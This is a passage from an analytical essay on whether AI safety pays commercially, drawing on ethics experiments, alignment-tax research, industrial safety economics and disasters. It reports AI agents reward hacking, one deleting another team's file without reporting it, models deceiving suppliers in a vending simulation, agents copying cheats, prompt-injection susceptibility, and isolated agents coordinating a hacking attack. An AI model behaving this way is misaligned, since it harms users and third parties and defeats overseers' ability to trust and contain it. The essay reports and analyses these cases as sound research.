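Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, report three studies of dilemmas in which selfish choices benefit the individual and harm the group. In the first two, people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. The second also suggested that penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one. The third supported the claim that whether people consider the size of a penalty depends on which kind of decision they think they are making.

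If this is right, a weak penalty does harm in two ways. It prompts people to calculate whether the penalized act is worthwhile, and because the penalty is small, they decide to go ahead. A strong penalty also prompts them to calculate, but it deters them. The claim that safety is profitable could work the same way, harmless when safety is very profitable and most damaging when the advantage is small or doubtful. This is an extrapolation, however, because penalties change the consequences of a choice, whereas a speech about the advantages of safety changes only the reasons people have in mind.

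Some evidence suggests that a commercial setting alone can change behaviour. In a review of research on social dilemmas, Weber, Kopelman and Messick describe an experiment by Pillutla and Chen in which people decided how much to contribute to a common project. People behaved more competitively when the project was a joint investment fund than when it was a social event, which Pillutla and Chen attribute to the norms associated with each setting. However, the experiment compared two kinds of project, not two arguments for the same ethical choice. None of the experiments in this section tested what happens when people are persuaded that doing right is profitable and the profit then disappears, which is what we would need to know about an institution that defends safety by its advantages.

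Putting a price on bad conduct does not always encourage it. In *Fee vs Fine*, participants could take money, but faced either a fee beforehand or a fine of the same size afterwards. The fee reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant effect overall. With a penalty, some people took more than they would have without one, and others stopped taking money altogether. The fee was better at making people stop, even though it looks more like an ordinary price.

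*Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) applies the idea of a business decision to Ford. In the 1970s, under intense competition from Volkswagen and other small-car makers, Ford rushed its Pinto into production, although its engineers had found in crash tests that the fuel tank could rupture. The company put dollar values on a redesign, lawsuits and lives, and concluded that paying off the lawsuits would be cheaper. More than two dozen people were killed or injured in fires before Ford recalled the car.

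Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few of the executives thought they were doing anything unethical, because the analysis had hidden the moral question, an effect they call "ethical fading". Unlike the managers of the V-22 Osprey, Ford had the test results, and it treated them as a cost. The case illustrates ethical fading but can't test it, since the same records would fit executives who knew they were doing wrong. It does show how race pressure and business reasoning can work together. Competition made the delay expensive, and the analysis treated that expense as comparable with deaths.

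Standards may also slip gradually. Bazerman and his colleague Francesca Gino paid people for each estimate they approved of the money in jars, and fined them if they were caught approving an exaggerated one. Participants were twice as likely to approve the same inflated final estimate when the figures had crept up over 16 rounds as when they had jumped. A company that answers each of a rival's shortcuts with a slightly larger one might move far from its safety standards without ever making a decision that felt like abandoning them.

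### Participants, boards and ministries

Players in the race game had two minutes to make each decision, alone and without any discussion, against an anonymous stranger. The prize was enough to buy a cup of coffee. A company's board, by contrast, decides as a group over weeks or months, with advice from lawyers and shareholders to answer to. It can talk to its rivals within the limits of competition law, and it will meet them again. A ministry's situation is even less like the game, because the officials who choose speed seldom collect the prize themselves.

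Reputation and the chance to negotiate should make restraint easier for companies than it was in the game. But a lead worth billions is more tempting than £2, and a director who would give up £2 of their own on principle may feel they have no right to give up the shareholders' money.

Past dealings also affect whether people cooperate. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants bid for truffles as purchasing agents of two firms, and could earn more together by keeping their bids low. Over two sessions, the researchers' accomplices taught some participants to cooperate and others to compete. When the participants then met in new pairs without the accomplices, those who had learned to cooperate cooperated more than the others, and mixed pairs settled on cooperation more often than on competition. But a large change in payoffs that favoured competition did more than anything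 else to break established habits. A similar change in incentives may break an institution's habit of testing.

One experiment also provides direct evidence that results from students can mislead researchers about managers. Weber and colleagues report that in 1990 Wit and Wilke asked 124 undergraduates and 239 working managers to imagine running a chemical company. They could store its waste, which suited the company in the short term, or treat it, which was better for the community in the long term. Either the parent company or the government offered rewards and penalties to influence their choice.

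The students responded equally well to rewards from the parent company and from the government. Among the managers, the company's rewards were very effective, but the government's were counterproductive. The business incentive worked on people in business when the company offered it, but a government that rewards companies for being careful can't assume that managers will respond as they would to their own employer.

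## What safety measures cost or gain in AI models

Managers have to choose between safety and performance only where the two conflict in the product itself. Most race models assume a conflict, because they treat safety as a single quantity that developers can increase only by giving up speed or capability. In real AI systems, safety work includes both training a model to do what users ask and removing hacking knowledge from it, and there is no reason to expect these measures to affect speed or capability equally.

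### The alignment tax

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing a model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer), gives an exact definition. If J(θ₀) is the model's score on reasoning tests before the training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

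If a model's score drops from 80 to 74, the tax is 6 points. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes. This definition treats the loss as certain, but only measurement can show whether it occurs.

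The result also depends on which abilities the tests cover. In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained on human preferences. People wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers they would rank highly. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues, reports that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing GPT-3 had needed.

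But the trained models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in, although a gap remained on a few tests. The trained models were much better as assistants but may have been slightly worse as translators, a loss few customers would have noticed.

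In another 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human preferences lowered small models' scores on many tests, but larger models scored as well as before or better.

### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Research since 2025 has found a sharper conflict in reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) studies models that developers first train to reason and then train to refuse harmful requests. Reasoning training made the models better at hard problems but also more willing to help with harmful ones. Safety training made them refuse harmful requests again but weakened their reasoning.

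The loss in accuracy depended on the training examples. One set, which taught the model to refuse at once with almost no reasoning, reduced the share of harmful answers from about 60 percent to below 1 percent but lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percent. Another set, in which the examples included reasoning that led to a safe answer, lowered accuracy by only about 7 percent, but about 31 percent of the model's answers were still harmful.

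*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, suggests that the dilemma is avoidable. The three models that best resisted attempts to make them misbehave were all reasoning models, and the study attributes their resistance to their ability to reflect on a request before answering. But two of the three came from the same OpenAI family, so OpenAI's safety training may explain the result equally well. The study also found that later training and distillation (training one model to imitate another) may weaken a model's safety, which fits the first half of the *Safety Tax* result.

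The safety tax may come mostly from adding safety last. A short round of refusal training at the end can disrupt abilities the model has already acquired, whereas a developer who combines safety and capability training can monitor both sets of scores throughout. Several of the remedies that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews are meant to limit this disruption. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. Others use better training examples, such as ones that a reasoning model has written itself.

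The 2025 survey reports that merging, which combines the parameters of models from before and after the training, worked best in an early comparison of remedies. Even the methods it describes as successful left a small loss. A company can therefore reduce the tax in reasoning models, but it has to spend research time to do so.

### Filters around the model

A developer can also screen a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that make a model answer almost any question it should refuse.

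*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude. It also increased the computing needed for answers by 23.7 percent. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore produce about 19 percent fewer answers, which is a serious loss when customers are waiting for capacity.

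A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported much lower overhead. Every exchange goes through a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it answers. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe needs hardly any extra computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system used a fortieth of the computing of a version that ran the larger classifier on every exchange, and Anthropic put the remaining overhead at about 1 percent.

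The new system refused 0.05 percent of live traffic. This is not strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38, which was an increase in refusals in a sample. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses per thousand queries in the new version than in the other three Anthropic compared, so Anthropic did not have to accept a weaker filter to lower its cost.

A low average rate of wrong refusals can still mean a large loss for a few people. A filter for biological weapons may block a virologist's legitimate questions every week without ever affecting a novelist. If the wrongly refused requests come mostly from such specialists, a rate of 0.05 percent could be trivial for Anthropic but give a laboratory good reason to buy from another company.

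### Removing a dangerous skill

Filters don't help much when a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run the model without the filter. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab that publishes its weights, tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

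The loss of hacking ability can look large or small. The model failed twice as many of the tasks, 19 percent instead of 9.5. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so by settling for 81 percent, Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking, and a score of 81 percent would probably do little to reassure people with those fears.

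Leaving hacking material out of training doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A comparison with rivals can't show how much performance was lost, though, because that would require the score of the same model trained with the hacking material left in. Moonshot also produced these figures itself, and Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders couldn't check them at launch because Moonshot had only promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

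A model that completes fewer attacks is less useful to security teams, who attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Better engineering can make a filter more efficient, but it can't remove this loss, because attackers and defenders want the same ability. A company that keeps its weights private can at least offer that ability to customers it has checked, but Moonshot could not do so with a model that anyone can download.

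### Agents that cheat

Safety and quality overlap much more when the risk is that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, will do its job dishonestly, because no customer would pay extra for that. One form of this is reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to pass the check on its work instead of doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

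In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests. It tested 20 models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
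| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), so the exact order among the leaders means little, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Grok. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private tests to AI developers.

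GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models on the market, so low cheating is clearly compatible with high performance. It is less clear that capability reduces cheating. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that Grok scores 46.3 percent on CursorBench 4.0, a programming test, between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8. Grok beats both in electrical engineering but trails Fable badly on Terminal-Bench, with 38.0 percent against 57.9. It is a strong model with mixed results, and one could not have predicted from these scores that it would cheat about twelve times as often as Opus 5.5.

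The other rows suggest that training matters a lot. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 to 4.1 percent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Google's ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, depending on the model. Models from one developer tend to share training methods, so 20 models give much less evidence about the effect of capability than 20 unrelated systems would.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether cheating varies with capability in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Agents had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated network, within rules about what they could attack. An automated monitor checked each attempt for actions that broke the rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and cheating showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that training techniques have a large influence. However, its monitor misses some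 cheating, and if more capable models are better at concealing it, cheating could increase with capability without the results showing it.

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may also cheat more when it joins a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. A business that picks a model for its low cheating rate and then runs hundreds of copies together may not get that low rate.

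Cheating can also distort measurements of the alignment tax. On a test with a loophole, an agent that exploits it scores higher than one that tries honestly and fails. If a developer trains a model not to cheat, its score may fall even though it does as much real work as before. Some of the measured tax may therefore be the loss of points the model had gained by cheating.

Honesty is harder to justify commercially when an agent deceives someone other than its user. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as it can. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, averaging $14,428, compared with $10,537 for Grok and $9,235 for Opus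 5.5.

These results show that a model with a low rate of reward hacking, such as Opus 5.5, can still cheat other people on its owner's behalf. The vending machine's owner has a clear interest in an agent that reports its takings accurately, but much less interest in one that deals honestly with suppliers. The results don't show that deceit was profitable, because no honest model took part for comparison.

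### When safety scores rise with capability

If safety and performance often go together, a developer may get some safety without trying. Ren and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on general tests, then measured how closely that score correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. For well-known benchmarks of truthfulness and moral judgement, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models identically.

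A company could therefore improve its results on such benchmarks just by training a more capable model, and then present ordinary progress as safety work. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. Other dangers did not shrink as models improved. More capable models knew more that would be useful for making weapons, so they became less safe on that measure.

Where safety scores rise with capability, the two don't conflict, but a company that cared only about capability would get the same result without a safety policy. The claim that safety is a competitive advantage therefore matters only for safety properties that take separate effort.

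Later evidence suggests that several important safety properties do not reliably improve with capability. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. One of the three safest models in the Huawei study had only 20 billion parameters, while the largest had 235 billion. Hacking is a recent example of a danger that grows with capability. Kimi's score on the hacking test would have risen from 33 to 90.5 percent if Moonshot had not intervened.

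Being good at computer tasks evidently doesn't protect an agent from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it work for the attacker. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's tests, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a 64.7 percent chance of falling for at least one of 15 attacks. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had a 2.3 percent chance, and Anthropic's Claude models came close behind. Yet Kimi had almost matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, which tests computer tasks.

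Developers still have a commercial reason to work on this, because customers don't want outsiders to control their agents. Properties like these probably best support the argument that safety is a competitive advantage. They take effort, but they make the product better for the buyer, though buyers may not notice or pay for them. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, told TechCrunch that he hoped the tracker would start a "race to the top" on safety, and it seems most likely to do so for these properties.

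### Lost uses and lost time

The conflicts that are hardest to solve through engineering arise when a customer wants something that a safety rule forbids. Public benchmarks may understate how common these conflicts are. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would score highest. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, so a developer can offset some wrong refusals by refusing more of the harmful requests. A buyer would therefore need to see the two rates separately.

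More importantly, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and for which Artificial Analysis sees no legitimate use. It deliberately omits matters of judgement or context, such as bias and data privacy. This is a sensible start, but customers and developers are most likely to disagree about the cases it omits. A biological weapons filter will rarely interfere with a bank's work. The Department of War, however, wants models without limits on lawful military use and objects to restrictions that another buyer might never notice.

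A more accurate filter doesn't help a buyer like that. Anthropic's classifiers became less of a burden because most of the original burden came from unnecessary computing and from refusing harmless requests by mistake. When a developer refuses a request on purpose and the customer still wants the answer, the developer can end the conflict only by changing the rule or losing that use of the model.

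Testing takes time but doesn't change the model. AISI's researchers read through the records of their published capability tests by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. They report that this slows their work and that cheating can ruin an evaluation. Cheating seriously affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another independent evaluator. Safety work that reduces cheating would also make testing quicker, though a model that cheats rarely and skilfully might take longer to check than one whose frequent cheating is easy to spot.

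When a rival speeds up, a developer loses more by waiting for safety checks, though a filter takes no more computing than before. AISI warns that faster releases may pressure outside evaluators to skip some checks. An evaluator with a week instead of a month has to rely more on automated monitoring, which is faster than human review but misses some cheating by models.

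## Whether safety has paid in business

A company that delays a release for testing, or turns away a customer whose intended use it forbids, may hope to recover the loss through fewer accidents, lower costs or more loyal buyers. AI companies have not sold to the public for long enough to show whether this works. Economists have used decades of records from factories and power stations to study whether safety pays.

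### Inspections and reactors

Comparing the profits of safe and dangerous firms doesn't show whether safety pays. Profitable firms can afford better equipment, so safety may be a result of profit instead of its cause, and good managers may produce both safety and profit. Researchers need something that makes some firms safer for reasons unrelated to how well they are doing.

From 1996 to 2006, California's state inspectorate chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 inspected firms with 409 others from the same industries and regions, matched as closely as possible in size. It uses workers' compensation claims to measure injuries because firms often keep fuller injury logs after an inspection, which can make safety seem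 to get worse. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and their cost fell by 26 percent.

The inspections did no visible harm to business. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated effect on sales was a gain of 0.2 percent, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.4 percent to a gain of 8.8 percent, so inspections could have reduced sales by about 8 percent without the study detecting it.

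In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Levine (2012) estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this comes from lower compensation costs. The rest depends on a survey in which most executives said that each dollar of direct costs leads to another two to five dollars in indirect costs, such as lost production. The estimate also doesn't subtract what firms spent to satisfy the inspectors.

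If safety saved the firms even part of that money, they had a financial reason to act before an inspector came, but they waited. It seems that safety can be profitable and still need somebody to insist on it. The firms had 34 employees on average, and a manager in a firm that size may never have added up what injuries cost, or may have kept postponing a repair that would pay for itself only later.

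Although the study is described as "randomized", the US Department of Labor rated its evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw and had to choose a comparison group themselves. A later federal trial, supported by the foundation Arnold Ventures, used a real lottery among 13,251 workplaces, most of them far more dangerous than average. Serious injuries fell by only 3 percent at the workplaces picked in the lottery, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial found no effect on business outcomes. Both studies suggest that this kind of safety costs firms little, but neither shows that it gives them a competitive advantage.

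Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely, because its worst accident would harm many people besides its owners and customers. Around 2000, after many American states deregulated electricity, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes over the same period at those that price-regulated utilities kept. The sold reactors had, if anything, fewer malfunctions, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced substantially more electricity.

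Hausman suggests that profit explains both results. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money each day it is shut down, and the incidents that regulators worry about often lead to shutdowns. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

In a replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected several problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller reduction in emergency shutdowns. The reduction was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. This is still evidence against the fear that profit-seeking owners would be reckless, but it gives little support to the idea that competition made them careful.

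Hausman stresses that the explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since otherwise the owner could keep earning while the danger grew. It would also apply less to an owner who expects to close a plant soon, because that owner has fewer future profits to protect and may skip repairs. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so Hausman had to assume that it rises and falls with fires and malfunctions. That is plausible, but a plant could prevent most small incidents and still be badly prepared for a catastrophe.

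### Good conduct and good results

A larger body of research examines whether companies that treat workers, customers and the environment well also make more money. *Does it Pay to Be Good...And Does it Matter?* (Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh, 2009) combined 251 studies and found an average correlation of 0.13 between social and financial performance, so differences in one account for less than 2 percent of the differences in the other. Hardly any of the conditions researchers had examined changed this result much. The exception was misconduct that became public, so the penalty for being caught may be easier to detect than the reward for behaving well.

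Reverse causation alone could produce a correlation that small, because rich companies have more to spend on good works. Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, show that the result also depends on what is compared. They took the research choices made in six influential articles, which had reached conflicting conclusions from the same data, and ran about 3,200 models that combined those choices in different ways. Companies with better social records than others tended to have better financial results, but a company's financial results tended to be worse in years when its social record was better than usual for that company.

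The second pattern is closer to the decision a board faces, which is whether to do more than it does now. It counts against the view that responsibility is profitable, though perhaps less than it seems to, since a company pays for a new safety department immediately and may wait years for any benefit.

Levine uses the federal safety agency's voluntary programme to show how easily selection can mislead here. The programme's members have injury rates far below the average for their industries, but a workplace needs a below-average rate to join and stay in. If 100 average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still qualify after a few lucky years, and the programme would seem to have made them safer.

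Strict rules might make companies more competitive when voluntary good conduct doesn't. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental regulation can do this by forcing managers to look for improvements they would otherwise put off. The weak version of this Porter hypothesis says that rules lead to innovation, and the strong version says that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications, finds consistent support for the weak version, while the evidence for the strong one varies with the circumstances.

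*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) examined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole regions and countries than in studies of firms and industries.

One reason for that difference may be that a country can gain from rules that put some of its firms out of business. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, studied a Chinese regulation of the late 1990s. Among firms in less polluting industries, productivity rose by an average of 5 percent relative to unregulated firms. Some of the gain came from better technology, but some came from weaker firms closing and business shifting to stronger ones, so the regulation was not a competitive advantage for the firms that closed.

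A regulation also binds a firm's domestic competitors, so complying with it doesn't put the firm behind them. The Porter hypothesis therefore supports government regulation of AI more than it supports voluntary caution by a single lab.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

Unlike averages over thousands of firms, official inquiries into disasters show what happens inside an organisation when a safety problem conflicts with a deadline, because investigators can read the memos and question the people who wrote them.

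In the early 1980s, NASA tried to run the space shuttle rather like an airline, carrying satellites for paying customers and promising "routine and economical" flights. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explains that flying more often lowered the cost of each flight, so NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed only nine in 1985, and those strained it badly. NASA's head, James Beggs, had told the Senate in 1982 that safety, reliability and the control of operating costs were all primary objectives. NASA did not have to rank these objectives as long as they were compatible.

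Much of the pressure affected NASA's work without anyone deciding to take a risk. NASA had scheduled 15 flights for 1986, and its two flight simulators could train crews for 12 to 15 a year. Some launch staff worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off. NASA also let customers change their launch dates without penalty, and one request changed the cargo of four flights.

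Challenger broke up because the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets failed. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After one failed in 1985, the agency placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to the commission that investigated the accident, the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

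NASA had made this safety requirement binding in writing, but it never stopped a flight. The person who could waive it was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. By then, the commission found, NASA and its contractor Thiokol had failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally come to treat it as an acceptable risk.

The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius) because cold stiffened the O-rings. Thiokol's managers first supported them, then reversed the recommendation during a teleconference with NASA. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

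Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lower. A manager who cared only about cost could justify either launching or postponing, depending on which estimate they used. Suppose that losing a shuttle costs NASA 1,000 times as much as postponing a launch, and that postponing removes the risk. At 1 in 100, postponing is worth ten times what it costs, and at 1 in 100,000, it is worth a hundredth of what it costs.

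After the Challenger accident, the shuttles did not fly again for 32 months, and NASA lost most of its commercial satellite business. Safety had been good business, but the people with a schedule to keep had to believe that about a particular launch on a cold morning, not just in general.

Boeing had even stronger commercial reasons to be careful, because passengers don't want to fly on aircraft that crash. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes Boeing hurrying to catch up with Airbus, which had brought out a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 that airlines were ordering in large numbers. Boeing responded by putting new engines on its old 737. It sold the new model partly on the claim that existing 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines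 $1 million off each aircraft if they did.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Emphasising the software to regulators or airlines might have led to the training that Boeing had promised to avoid, and the company left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

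The grounding that followed cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. Giving the Southwest discount on all of the roughly 5,000 aircraft it had sold by then would have cost about $5 billion. Training alone might not have prevented both crashes, but even considering only its own interests, Boeing would have done better to pay for both the training and a second sensor.

Two disasters can't show how often schedule pressure ends this badly, because investigators don't write reports about organisations that avoided an accident by postponing a launch.

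### What AI customers pay for

Anthropic looks like the best evidence that safety helps sell AI. In *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (July 2026), Constantin described it as the most valuable startup in the world and the most isolated lab in the industry. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, and it was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Constantin argues that its success and its isolation are connected.

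Customers may trust a company that is willing to stand alone, but success may also be what makes standing alone possible, since a company whose products are in great demand can more easily withstand losing a government contract and annoying its peers. Research on responsible companies has the same problem. Constantin writes that six months earlier Anthropic had "led on the models" and been "loudest on the ethics". We can't tell from its growth alone which of the two customers were paying for, because a programmer who picks Claude for its better code adds as much to Anthropic's revenue as one who admires its policies.

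Restrictions on open-weight models might improve safety by keeping dangerous abilities from criminals, but they would also benefit a company that keeps its own weights private by hindering its cheaper competitors.

A sudden change in demand after a company changes its conduct is better evidence of whether safety attracts customers than long-term growth, because the product stays the same. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Within days, its Claude app was first among free apps in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, as TechCrunch reported at the time. Claude had not improved that weekend, so model quality can't explain the jump.

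The jump may still be weak evidence of what safety is worth. The dispute introduced Anthropic to people who had never heard of it, and publicity increases downloads whatever its cause. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time, so some users were probably leaving ChatGPT in protest more than they were choosing Claude. The app was also free, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which don't usually change suppliers over a weekend. The dispute also concerned limits on surveillance and weapons, and people who approved of those limits had not necessarily thought about whether Anthropic was guarding well against engineered pandemics.

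A choice experiment could separate these motives. Researchers would ask people to choose between pairs of AI models that differ in price, ability and safety record, and use many such choices to estimate how much of one quality people would give up for another. If buyers were evenly divided between a $20 monthly subscription and a $23 one that was identical except for having passed an independent safety test, the test would be worth about $3 a month to a typical buyer. Because the money is imaginary, people tend to give answers that make them look good. Participants are also told which model is safer, which they would have to find out for themselves when actually buying one.

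Opinion polls show that people are worried about AI, but not that they will pay for safety. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent said development was too slow. A cautious lab would have an enormous market if people's purchases reflected this worry, but buyers can't easily reward a lab for slowing down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might sensibly vote for regulation and keep using whichever model works best, so the poll is more relevant to what politicians can gain from safety than to what companies can.

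### What failures have cost

The business consequences of failing at safety are easier to see. Character.AI, which offered chatbots that played friends, partners and fictional characters, declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's report, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, describes lawsuits the company had faced over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of over $32 million, about 3 percent of its earlier billion-dollar valuation.

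This gives rivals a good reason to protect their young users. However, the lawsuits may not have caused the company to fail, since a startup can also fail because its product is expensive to run or it loses users. Character.AI also said that the service would keep running and that user data would pass to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

The people who built the company had also taken out much of its value before the lawsuits began. In August 2024, Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in a deal that also bought out its early investors. News reports put the deal at about $2.7 billion. The first lawsuit over a child's death came two months later. A founder might conclude from this history that a risky product can pay very well for anyone who leaves early enough. Bankruptcy limits what injured families can collect, because they have to share whatever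 remains with the other creditors.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

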